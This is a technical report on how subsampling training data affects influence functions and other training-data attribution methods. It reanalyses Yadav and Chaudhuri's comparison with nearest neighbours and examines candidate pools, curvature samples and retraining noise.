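# How subsampling the training data affects influence functions and other training-data attribution methods

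## What do influence functions compute, and where does subsampling enter?

Training-data attribution scores a machine-learning model's training examples by how much each one contributed to the model's behaviour on a particular input. If an image classifier mistakes a photograph of a dog for a fish, for example, attribution should identify the training photographs that led to the mistake. Developers use these scores to debug models and clean their data, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) also mentions using them to pay the people who hold rights in the data.

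Influence functions are one of the most studied ways to get these scores. Statisticians used them in the 1970s to find single observations that sway a fitted model, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The method needs only one trained model and a formula. The full formula takes too much computation for a large network, so practitioners work with samples of the training data, which may change the resulting explanation. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) found that influence functions behaved much like a plain list of the training examples most similar to the input, and they suspected that subsampling was the reason.

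### The effect of removing one example

A model has parameters $\theta$, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. A loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

The input that needs explaining is the query, $q$. The direct way to find out whether a training example $z$ mattered is to delete it, train again and look at the query. The leave-one-out effect is the resulting change in the query's loss,

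$$\Delta(z,q)=L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters after training without $z$. If the effect is positive, the model does worse on the query without $z$, so $z$ was helping.

This takes one retraining per training example, and in practice many more, because two runs on the same data start from different random parameters, see the data in a different order and produce different models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using a training set of 1,024 passages. They averaged over 50 random seeds, and for each seed they trained one model on the full set and 50 on reduced sets, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

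### From a small change of weight to a score

The influence function avoids retraining by asking about a tiny change instead of a deletion. Koh and Liang give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels the term for $z$ in the average, which amounts to deleting it. At a minimum the gradient (the vector of first derivatives with respect to the parameters) is zero:

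$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

This condition holds for every small $\epsilon$, so one can differentiate it with respect to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$ that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The chain rule then carries the movement of the parameters over to the query:

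$$\frac{dL(q,\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying by $-1/n$ turns extra weight into removal:

$$\Delta(z,q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,s(z,q),\qquad s(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The quantity $s(z,q)$ is the influence score. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every training example and has no bearing on the ranking.

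Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign because they define influence as the effect of adding weight, while Sindlinger and colleagues and Li and colleagues use the removal form. This report uses the removal form from here on, so a positive score predicts that removing the example would raise the query's loss. A definition based on removal can also have the opposite sign. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) subtract the value after removal from the value before it, so a helpful example gets a negative score when the measured quantity is the loss.

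Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. Its loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, and it is trained on 100 numbers whose average is 3, so $\hat\theta=3$ and the Hessian is 1. Suppose one training number is 8 and the query's true value is 2. The query gradient is $3-2=1$ and the training gradient is $3-8=-5$, so the score is $-5$ and the predicted effect of removing the 8 is $-5/100=-0.05$. Retraining without the 8 moves the average to $292/99\approx2.949$ and reduces the query's loss from 0.5 to 0.4508, a change of $-0.0492$. The loss falls because the 8 had moved the model's prediction away from the query's true value, and the predicted change has the right sign and nearly the right size.

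With many parameters, the inverse Hessian scales the gradient of the loss on $z$ according to how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. For a gradient of the same size, removing $z$ moves the parameters far in flat directions, where movement barely raises the average loss on the remaining training examples, and hardly moves them in sharply curved ones.

### What neural networks do to the assumptions

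The derivation assumes a twice-differentiable, strictly convex loss with a single lowest point, training that has reached that point, and an invertible Hessian. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions. Koh and Liang tested such a model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They removed the 500 training images with the largest scores one at a time, retraining after each removal, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

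Neural networks violate all these conditions. Their loss has many minima, so a retrained network can land in a different one for reasons unrelated to the missing example. Developers usually stop training before the network reaches a minimum. The Hessian at the stopping point tends to have zero or negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. If any eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian has no inverse, and if some are negative, the inverse has the wrong sign in those directions.

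The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal, replacing $H^{-1}$ with $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones, and a very large $\lambda$ leaves the curvature with little effect. Most current implementations also replace the Hessian with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), which drops the network's second derivatives and has no negative eigenvalues. Many then approximate the GGN layer by layer with K-FAC or EK-FAC.

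Koh and Liang report a correlation of 0.86 between the repaired score and the effect of real removals for a small convolutional network on MNIST, with damping of 0.01. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, got much worse results on the same kind of data. They deleted random training examples one at a time and compared the scores with the measured changes by rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and around 0 for an unrelated one. For a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network, the rank correlation was 0.01 when they retrained from the original starting point and 0.35 when they continued from the trained parameters. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, it was −0.06 and 0.09.

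Li and colleagues' test is harder than Koh and Liang's. Koh and Liang looked at the 100 examples with the largest scores and retrained from the existing parameters, whereas Li and colleagues removed examples at random, and a random example usually has a tiny effect that is hard to detect. When Li and colleagues averaged both scores and effects over 50 seeds, two compressed versions of the influence score had rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects. So the score also helps predict the effect of removal in a language model, but only roughly.

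Bae and colleagues also found that the scores predict the solution of a modified training problem well. This problem raises the loss on $z$ while penalising changes in the network's other predictions and in its parameters. The rank correlation between the scores and the solution was 0.99 for the perceptron and 0.76 for ResNet-20. On their reading, influence functions in neural networks estimate, fairly accurately, the effect of a local change to the trained network rather than the result of a new training run.

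### Two simpler scores

Gradient similarity replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score is the dot product $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, or the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It indicates whether a training step on $z$ would also reduce the loss on the query $q$, but ignores how the loss on the rest of the training data would change.

A nearest-neighbour explanation also doesn't use the loss. It represents the query and each training example by the network's activations in a chosen layer, then lists the $k$ training examples closest to the query. Yadav and Chaudhuri use the last layer and cosine distance, because in that layer the nearest neighbour's label matched the network's prediction most often.

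Logistic regression makes the difference between these scores visible. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\sigma(y\theta^{\top}x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label of an input $x$. Koh and Liang work out the influence score for this model, which in the removal sign is

$$s(z,q)=y_q\,y\cdot\sigma(-y_q\hat\theta^{\top}x_q)\cdot\sigma(-y\hat\theta^{\top}x)\cdot x_q^{\top}H^{-1}x.$$

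If all inputs have the same norm, a nearest-neighbour search on the raw inputs ranks by $x_q^{\top}x$ alone. The influence score also contains the product of the labels, the probability $\sigma(-y\hat\theta^{\top}x)$ that the model gives to the wrong label for the training example, and the inverse Hessian. Training examples that the model fits badly therefore count for more, which is why outliers can dominate. The corresponding probability for the query is the same for all training examples, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Gradient similarity includes the labels and the wrong-label probabilities but not the inverse Hessian.

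Koh and Liang trained such a model to tell 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so $x_q^{\top}x$ is never negative either, and without the Hessian every training 7 counts as helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful. The full score, which includes the Hessian, identifies many training 7s that harm the prediction even though they share the test image's label and some of its ink.

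### Testing scores on groups instead of single examples

Removing a single example is a poor way to evaluate any of these methods. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), the effect of removing one example is so noisy that a stable estimate may need an extremely large number of training runs, while the effect of removing a group is steadier. Researchers have therefore largely moved to the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023) to compare attribution methods.

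To compute it, one draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each with the same fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, trains a model on each and records its output $f$ on the query. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS for one query is the rank correlation between predictions and outputs,

$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q,\hat\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}s(z,q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

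and the LDS of a method is the average over many queries. With the removal sign, a helpful example has a positive score and lowers the loss when it is present, so $f$ has to be a quantity that rises as the model improves. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use the negative loss for text and the log-odds of the correct class for images.

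Suppose four training examples have scores 4, 1, 0 and −2, and the random halves contain examples {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Adding the scores in each half gives predictions of 5, 2, 1 and −2. If the retrained models' negative losses on the query are −0.2, −0.5, −0.4 and −0.9, the method ranks the two middle subsets in the wrong order and its LDS is 0.8.

The LDS still takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues put the requirement at 100 to 500 models, and careful work can use far more. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using 40 seeds for each of 300 random halves of the data. The LDS is also a weak test of whether the ten highest-ranked examples are the right ten, because every prediction sums attribution scores over half the training set. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points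 out that this summing also lets one wildly wrong attribution score spoil the result for a query.

### Where the training set is subsampled

People who say that they "subsampled the training data" for attribution may mean quite different things. Written with its samples showing, the damped influence score is

$$s(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{z_i\in C}\nabla^2L(z_i,\hat\theta)+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad z\in P.$$

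The candidate pool $P$ contains the examples to be scored and affects only the last factor. The curvature sample $C$ contains the examples used to estimate the Hessian in the middle factor. A retraining subset $S$ contains the examples used to train a new model, whose parameters $\hat\theta(S)$ replace $\hat\theta$ wherever it appears.

A two-parameter example shows how much the effects of these choices differ. Suppose the query gradient is $(1,1)$, the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, and there is no damping. Example $a$ has gradient $(2,0)$ and scores $2/4=0.5$. Example $b$ has gradient $(0,1)$ and scores $1/0.25=4$, so $b$ is by far the better explanation.

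If the candidate pool misses $b$, the score of $a$ is still 0.5, but $a$ now heads the list. Shrinking the pool doesn't change the remaining scores, but it leaves gaps that a reader of the list cannot see. If the pool is complete but the curvature sample yields a Hessian with both entries equal to 1, then $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1, so their order flips even though nothing is missing. An error in the curvature sample affects every score. Retraining on a random half of the data changes both the gradients and the Hessian, so the old scores don't determine the new ones.

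Retraining on subsets also has uses outside the formula. The LDS uses the retrained models to test an attribution method. Datamodels, an approach that Park and colleagues treat as ideal but compute-intensive, use them to compute the attribution scores without a Hessian. A regression predicts each retrained model's output from the list of examples it was trained on, and the fitted coefficients are the scores.

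Studies combine these choices differently. Koh and Liang scored the whole training set but estimated the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient with LiSSA. This iterative method starts from the query gradient and corrects it repeatedly, each time using the second derivatives at one randomly drawn example. They repeated a 5,000-step run ten times, making 50,000 draws, fewer than the 55,000 training images. Later versions draw a small batch at each step, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Yadav and Chaudhuri cut the candidate pool to 1,000 examples but retrained on the full training set minus the examples under test. Sindlinger and colleagues drew about five million sentences from a much larger corpus and used them as both the candidate pool and the curvature sample. This is a sensible way to save computation, but a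 surprising result could come from subsampling the pool or from subsampling the data used to estimate curvature.

### What it means for two explanations to be alike

The claim that subsampled influence functions "act like" nearest neighbours is also ambiguous. It can mean that both methods choose the same examples, which can be measured by the overlap between their top-$k$ lists. It can mean that both rank the candidate pool in a similar order, which can be measured by a rank correlation over the whole pool. Or it can mean that removing either method's top examples and retraining has a similar effect on the query.

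Two rankings can agree closely by one measure and not by another. If two methods rank 1,000 examples identically, except that the examples in places 1 to 10 for one method are in places 11 to 20 for the other, and vice versa, the rank correlation is 0.99999 but the two top-ten lists have no examples in common.

The training examples that look most relevant to a query can also differ from those that most affect the model's output. Li and colleagues compared a search by representation similarity with LoGRA, a gradient-based influence method, on OLMo-3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Another language model rated how relevant each method's top training example looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.83 for similarity search and 2.49 for LoGRA. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on the retrieved examples, the probability of the query's text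 rose far less for similarity search, with a score of 0.144 against 0.546 for LoGRA. This test is only a proxy for the leave-one-out effect, because it adds training on the examples instead of removing it.

Similar effects are the weakest of these kinds of evidence when the effects are small. If a training set holds hundreds of near-duplicates of the query, deleting any ten of them has almost no effect, and the same is true of deleting ten irrelevant examples. Two lists with no examples in common would then pass as equivalent. Yadav and Chaudhuri used this kind of evidence to compare their methods, removing examples and retraining.

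## Which experiment suggested that subsampled influence functions act like nearest neighbours?

The idea comes from a small comparison that Yadav and Chaudhuri published in 2021. They mainly wanted to know how nearest neighbours behave as explanations, and they included influence functions for comparison. They removed an explanation's examples from the training set, retrained the network and tested it on the query again. If those examples had been responsible for the prediction, the loss on the query should rise and the predicted class might change.

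Yadav and Chaudhuri found almost no difference between influence functions and nearest neighbours on this test, although there was good reason to expect influence functions to do better. Influence functions estimate the effect of removal, while nearest neighbours only measure similarity, and Koh and Liang had concluded from their logistic regression that influence captures the effect of training much more accurately.

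### How the comparison worked

Yadav and Chaudhuri chose the last layer for its label agreement. In that layer, the nearest training image's label matched the network's prediction for 99.8% of MNIST test images and 88.1% of CIFAR-10 test images. For the other 12% or so of CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest neighbour had a different label from the prediction even in this best layer, and there is little reason to think that removing that neighbour would weaken the prediction.

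They then took 500 test images as queries and removed the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 training images nearest to each. They retrained once for each query and number of removals, which makes 2,500 networks per dataset. Each time, they recorded the change in the query's loss and whether its predicted class changed, or "flipped".

The test of influence functions was smaller. It used 100 queries, a pool of 1,000 candidate training examples, and only the last layer's weights. Limiting the pool and limiting the weights both save computation. According to Koh and Liang, scoring $n$ examples for one query takes on the order of $np+rtp$ operations, where $p$ is the number of parameters and LiSSA makes $r$ runs of $t$ steps. The $np$ term is for the training gradients and the $rtp$ term is for the inverse Hessian. If $n$ and $rt$ are both 50,000, cutting the pool to 1,000 saves only about half the computation,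 because the Hessian term stays the same. Using only the last layer reduces $p$, and therefore both terms.

| | Nearest neighbours | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 500 | 100 |
| Training examples searched | all | 1,000 |
| Basis of the ranking | cosine distance between last-layer activations | influence scores for last-layer weights |
| Predictions flipped, CIFAR-10 | 19–23% | 19–23% |
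| Predictions flipped, MNIST | at most 1% | 0% |

The changes in loss were no easier to interpret. On CIFAR-10 the average loss fell after the removals, although it should have risen. On MNIST the spread of the changes was about 100 times larger for one method than for the other. Neither the loss nor the flip rate showed a trend with the number of examples removed.

Yadav and Chaudhuri suspected that subsampling was the cause and called for further investigation. They did not repeat the experiment with a larger pool, so this remained a conjecture.

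### Similar effects from different lists

The conjecture could mean that subsampling makes influence functions select the query's nearest neighbours. It could also mean that subsampling makes them select worse examples than they otherwise would, so that removing those examples does no more damage than removing nearest neighbours. Yadav and Chaudhuri compared only the effects of removal and did not measure how many of the examples selected by influence functions were also nearest neighbours.

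On CIFAR-10 the lists can hardly have overlapped much. The pool held 2% of the 50,000 training images, so if Yadav and Chaudhuri drew it at random, it would contain on average fewer than one of a query's 20 nearest neighbours. Influence functions could still have favoured the most similar images in the pool, but most of these would not be the images that the nearest-neighbour search removed. The results therefore don't support the claim that the two methods pick the same examples. At most, they suggest that removing two mostly different sets of images had equally little effect.

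### The missing control

Retraining can flip a prediction even when the data is unchanged, so we can't tell how many flips the removals caused without knowing how many would have happened anyway. Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report the simplest control, which is to remove the same number of random examples and retrain.

The flip rate stays near 20% however many images are removed, which suggests that most of the flips would have happened anyway, by chance. If removing neighbours caused the flips, removing 20 images (0.04% of CIFAR-10's training set) should flip many more predictions than removing one (0.002%).

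Suppose retraining alone flips 18% of the queries, removing nearest neighbours flips another 1%, and removing the most influential examples instead flips another 3%. Influence functions would then be three times as good at finding examples that matter, but the experiment would show 19% of queries flipped for nearest neighbours and 21% for influence functions.

A background flip rate of around 20% would require the original and retrained networks to have error rates on the queries that average at least 10%. If a prediction flips, the network must have been wrong either before or after retraining, since two correct predictions are identical. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, as Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. Their own CIFAR-10 networks had error rates of about 6 to 8% and disagreed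 on 5.7 to 8.4% of test images after retraining on identical data. So either Yadav and Chaudhuri's networks were weaker than these or the removals themselves caused many errors.

Weaker networks would be enough to explain the result. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' main experiments, the disagreement between two runs was close to the error rate on both CIFAR-10 (5.7% disagreement, 6.0% error) and the harder CIFAR-100 (26.8% and 26.7%). If that pattern holds for error rates in between, a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy would flip about 20% of its predictions even with no training data removed. Networks commonly classify about 99% of MNIST test images correctly, so at most about 2% of predictions can flip by chance, and MNIST may appear stable only because it is easy.

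### A similar experiment with controls

*Datamodels* (2022), which introduced the retraining-based approach of the same name, includes a removal test on CIFAR-10 that is similar to Yadav and Chaudhuri's but much better controlled. For each of 100 test images, it compares the effects of removing the nearest neighbours in the second-to-last layer, the training examples with the highest last-layer influence scores, and random training images from the test image's class. The researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, trained ten networks on each reduced set, and used the average over 10,000 networks trained on the full set as the baseline.

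They measured the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class, and counted an average margin below zero as a misclassification. Even with the best comparison method, TracIn, they had to remove more than 600 training images per query to get 20% of the queries misclassified. TracIn adds up gradient similarities from several points during training. Nearest neighbours came second, ahead of influence functions.

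This makes it hard to believe that removing one to 20 neighbours caused most of Yadav and Chaudhuri's flips. The two measures differ because a single retrained network can flip a prediction that stays correct on average, which is also the problem with relying on a single retraining.

Some predictions do depend on a few training images. When the researchers chose images by datamodel coefficients instead, removing 40 was enough to change the prediction for 20% of the queries. So the test can detect large effects when the right images are removed, but neither nearest neighbours nor last-layer influence functions were good at finding those images.

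Researchers have since found other ways to reduce the effect of chance in removal tests. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses as queries 100 test images that five separately trained networks all classified correctly, which excludes many borderline cases. It averages over three new networks for each removal and uses random images of the same class as a control. The full procedure takes up to 1,800 retrainings per attribution method. Li and colleagues instead paired full and reduced runs that shared the same starting parameters and data order. They deleted the example from its batch, which shrank from eight passages to seven, without shifting any later batch. Most of the chance variation is then common to both runs, so the difference between them comes mainly from the missing example.

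### What 100 queries can detect

Even with a control, the influence test was too small to show a moderate difference between the methods. If the true flip rate is 20%, its standard error on 100 queries is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{100}}=0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. On 500 queries it is 1.8 points. For two independent sets of queries, the difference between the methods has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends almost 9 points either way. One method could flip 20% of predictions and the other 27%, and the experiment would often fail to tell them apart.

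Detecting a difference between 20% and 23% four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, would take about 2,900 queries per method, though using the same queries for both could reduce that number. The MNIST result is no more precise, since zero flips in 100 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### Why the loss fell

Loss should be more informative than flips, because it can change even when the predicted class doesn't. Influence functions predict that removing the examples at the top of their list will raise the query's loss. Nearest neighbours make no such prediction, because their ranking doesn't separate helpful examples from harmful ones, and a close neighbour with another label may have been harming the prediction. But most neighbours share the predicted label, so removing them should still raise the average loss for correctly classified queries.

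The fall on CIFAR-10 suggests that something had a larger effect than the removal did, most likely retraining noise. The usual loss for classifiers has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can determine the average. For example, if the loss rises by 0.01 on 99 of 100 queries, but drops from 5 to 0.1 on the last because retraining happened to correct a confident mistake, the average falls by about 0.04.

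The original network could also have contributed if it happened to do badly on the chosen queries. Every change in loss is measured against that network, so almost any retrained network would then look like an improvement, and adding more retrained networks wouldn't help. For well-trained networks, this effect is probably modest over a whole test set, but it can be larger over only 100 queries. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), the average CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94.42%, and networks with lucky random seeds reached just above 95%.

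A difference in training procedure would have the same effect. If the new networks trained for longer than the original, their losses could fall regardless of which examples were removed. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* raises this problem for Koh and Liang's test on a convolutional network, which continued training from the original network's parameters for 30,000 steps. When a network hasn't converged, such a test may measure the effect of the extra training rather than of removing the data.

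### Whether the two tests are comparable

The difference in spread on MNIST may also come from how the models were retrained. Yadav and Chaudhuri restricted the influence calculation to the last layer, but they don't make clear whether they also froze the other layers when they retrained. With frozen layers, retraining amounts to fitting a logistic regression on fixed activations, and leaving out a few of 60,000 images should barely change the result. Retraining the whole network is much noisier, so the spreads could differ greatly if only one test froze the layers.

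But this account doesn't fit the CIFAR-10 results well, because about a fifth of the predictions flipped with both methods, and refitting a single layer without a handful of images shouldn't flip that many. An outlier is another possible explanation. If one query's loss changes by 5 and the other 499 don't change at all, the standard deviation is 0.22, which could easily be 100 times the spread in a group without such a query. In either case, the changes in loss on MNIST are weak evidence that the two methods are alike.

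It is also unclear whether Yadav and Chaudhuri estimated the Hessian from the 1,000 examples they scored or from the whole training set. Their subsampling affected the candidate pool and may also have affected the curvature sample, so the conjecture covers two mechanisms.

### Three explanations that remain

The small pool may still have contributed to the result. It probably excluded most of the examples with the highest influence on each query, and a full search might have found examples whose removal had a larger effect. The comparison in *Datamodels* is some evidence that the small pool wasn't the whole explanation. Its influence lists included up to 1,280 images, so its pool must have been larger than 1,000, and last-layer influence functions still did no better than nearest neighbours.

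Restricting influence functions to the last layer explains the similarity more directly than subsampling does. The gradient for that layer's weights contains the same activations that the nearest-neighbour search compares, so both methods start from the same representation of the images and would be alike even if influence functions scored the entire training set. Yadav and Chaudhuri subsampled the training set and restricted the layers at the same time, so their results can't separate the two effects.

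Retraining noise is the best-supported explanation, given the flat flip rate, the falling loss and the much weaker effects in the controlled experiment. It would also hide any effect of the pool or the choice of layer. If noise produced nearly all the flips, random examples would also have seemed to act like nearest neighbours, and there would be no similarity to attribute to subsampling.

Separating these explanations takes three more runs: one with random removals, one with the full pool and one with influence scores from all layers. Checking whether the two methods choose the same examples takes much less compute, because it only requires comparing their lists, without retraining.

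## What is missed when only part of the training set is searched?

Searching a small candidate pool is the easiest kind of subsampling to analyse, because the examples in the pool keep the scores and relative order they would have in a full search. Any error in the results comes from the examples left out of the pool.

### What a random pool keeps

Suppose a researcher draws $m$ of the $n$ training examples at random. Every example has the same chance, $m/n$, of entering the pool, so on average the pool contains a share $m/n$ of the $k$ examples with the highest scores in the full training set. The chance that it contains none of them is

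$$\frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\approx\Big(1-\frac{m}{n}\Big)^{k}.$$

To find where the pool's best example would rank in the full set, line up all $n$ examples from the highest score to the lowest. The $m$ pool members divide the other $n-m$ examples into $m+1$ groups: those above the best pool member, those between each pool member and the next, and those below the worst. Because the draw is random, every group has the same expected size, $(n-m)/(m+1)$. The best pool member comes right after the first group, so its expected rank is

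$$1+\frac{n-m}{m+1}=\frac{n+1}{m+1},$$

and the expected rank of the $j$th best is $j$ times that.

With Yadav and Chaudhuri's CIFAR-10 numbers (50,000 training images and up to 20 removals per query), the formulas give:

| Pool size | True top 20 in the pool, on average | Chance of at least one | Expected full rank of the pool's best | Expected full rank of the pool's 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
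| 1,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 50 | 999 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 88% | 10 | 200 |
| 25,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 2 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 100% | 1 | 20 |

The top 20 images in a random pool of 1,000 are roughly a one-in-50 sample of the top 1,000 in the full training set of 50,000. The pool needs about 7,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the true top 20. To have a 95% chance of including all 20, it can leave out only about 128 images.

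Random subsampling drops the query's close neighbours at the same rate as distant examples, so it can't by itself turn an influence list into a list of nearest neighbours. But it can make the two lists look more alike if both methods search the same pool. The top 20s of two unrelated rankings of 50,000 examples share $20^2/50{,}000=0.008$ examples on average, but within a pool of 1,000 they share 0.4. Comparing top-20 lists inside a 2% pool is roughly like comparing top-1,000 lists in the full set, and two methods may agree fairly well on the top 1,000 while disagreeing about the top 20.

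### When the missing examples matter most

Missing the true top 20 matters little if the 50th example is nearly as influential as the first, which depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution around zero, the best of 50,000 examples scores on average only about 30% higher than the best of 1,000. If they follow a power law, the number of examples scoring above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$, and the score at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-1/a}$. With $a=2$, the 50th example's score is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 14%, of the first's.

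In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scanned about five million training sequences and found that, for most of their queries, a power law best fitted the top 500 scores. For their "shutdown" query, the fitted exponent is 2.28. By their formula, the 50th sequence would score about 18% as much as the first. But they also state that the standard deviation is infinite for this query, which fits a different definition of the exponent. Under that definition, the figure would be about 5%. By either definition, a small random pool would usually miss the sequences with by far the highest scores.

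The same work also shows why those sequences may not explain much on their own. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences, or 50,000 out of five million, accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no sequence had an influence above 1, the level at which adding another copy would multiply the probability of the model's output by about 2.7. They concluded that the outputs came from the combined contributions of many sequences. A random pool can give a fair picture of what kind of text those sequences contain, even if it misses nearly all of the top 20.

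Newer results suggest much stronger concentration, at least in pretraining. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) inferred scores from the simulated effects of training on random subsets. For four pretrained language models, only 53 to 56 of more than a million training examples had a non-zero score for the median query. After fine-tuning on three instruction datasets (FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu), about a third of the training examples had non-zero scores.

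A random 2% pool would contain, on average, about one of the examples that matter if there are 54 of them, and about 660 if there are 33,000. In the first case, it would contain none for a third of queries. The figure of 54 is probably too low, because the method penalises non-zero scores and so produces short lists partly by design. Grosse and colleagues used no such penalty and found influence spread over many more sequences.

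### Pools chosen by similarity

A researcher can choose training examples that resemble the query, rather than a random pool, and hope that they include the influential ones. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) did this for the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a dataset of about 390,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Scoring every pair took more than two hours per query. *FASTIF* scored only the $k$ pairs closest to the query in the model's final representation. With $k=1{,}000$, a faster Hessian estimate and four graphics processors, a query took about a minute and a half.

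To see what this left out, they computed the full ranking for 100 queries and checked how many of the most influential pairs were in the pool. A pool of 50,000 contained close to 60% of them, and a pool of 5,000 contained about 20%. Random pools of those sizes would contain about 13% and 1.3%, so similarity is a useful guide to influence. But the larger pool still missed about 40% of them, and the smaller one missed about 80%. The fastest time came from a pool of only the 1,000 nearest neighbours. These are all among the 5,000 nearest, so that pool can't have contained more than about 20% of the most influential pairs.

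Guo and colleagues also report correlations above 99% between their fast scores and the full ones, over 20 queries. This is compatible with the low recall because the fast method only scores examples in its pool, so the comparison can't include the examples the pool missed. The paper doesn't specify which examples it compared. Suppose four training examples have full scores of 10, 9, 1 and 0.5, and the pool contains only the last two. If the Hessian estimate is accurate, the fast method also gives them 1 and 0.5. The correlation is then perfect, even though the pool is missing the two most influential examples. The reported correlations are therefore good evidence that the fast Hessian estimate is accurate, but not that the pool contains the most influential examples.

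A retraining test partly supports searching only the neighbour pool. For ten queries, Guo and colleagues removed up to 100 of the training examples on either the fast list or the full list, then retrained. The loss changed by similar amounts for the two lists, and generally by more than for random removals. So a neighbour pool may be good enough for someone who only wants examples whose removal has some effect. But the test can't show that the two lists are equally good, because it used only ten queries and the effects were small.

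Searching only the query's $k$ nearest neighbours also makes the result resemble a nearest-neighbour explanation. With $k=1{,}000$, every example on the list is among the nearest 0.26% of the training set, whatever its influence score. Even 20 random picks from this pool would share 0.4 examples on average with the 20 nearest neighbours, about 390 times as many as 20 random picks from the whole training set. With $k=20$, the 20 most influential examples would be the 20 nearest neighbours, though possibly in a different order. If the influential examples look like the query, the filter may therefore be the only reason.

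Researchers still build pools this way. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained a fast attribution method on the output of a slow one. The slow method took two hours to score 100,000 training images for one generated image, so for each of 5,000 generated images they ran it only on the 10,000 nearest training images, as measured by DINO, a general-purpose image network. They note that this is suitable only if the pool contains the most influential images.

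Tests by Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the pool always contains the influential images. They ran the slow method over the whole training set for 110 other generated images. Before any extra training, similarity between captions predicted the slow method's ranking better than similarity between images, so the image features used to choose the pool were not the best available guide to influence. To train the fast method on images outside the pool, they also drew some at random and gave them the worst possible rank without scoring them. If any of those images were influential, the fast method was trained on the wrong ranks for them.

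### How studies of language models choose a pool

The problem is much bigger for language models because their training sets are so large. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single query takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, according to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024).

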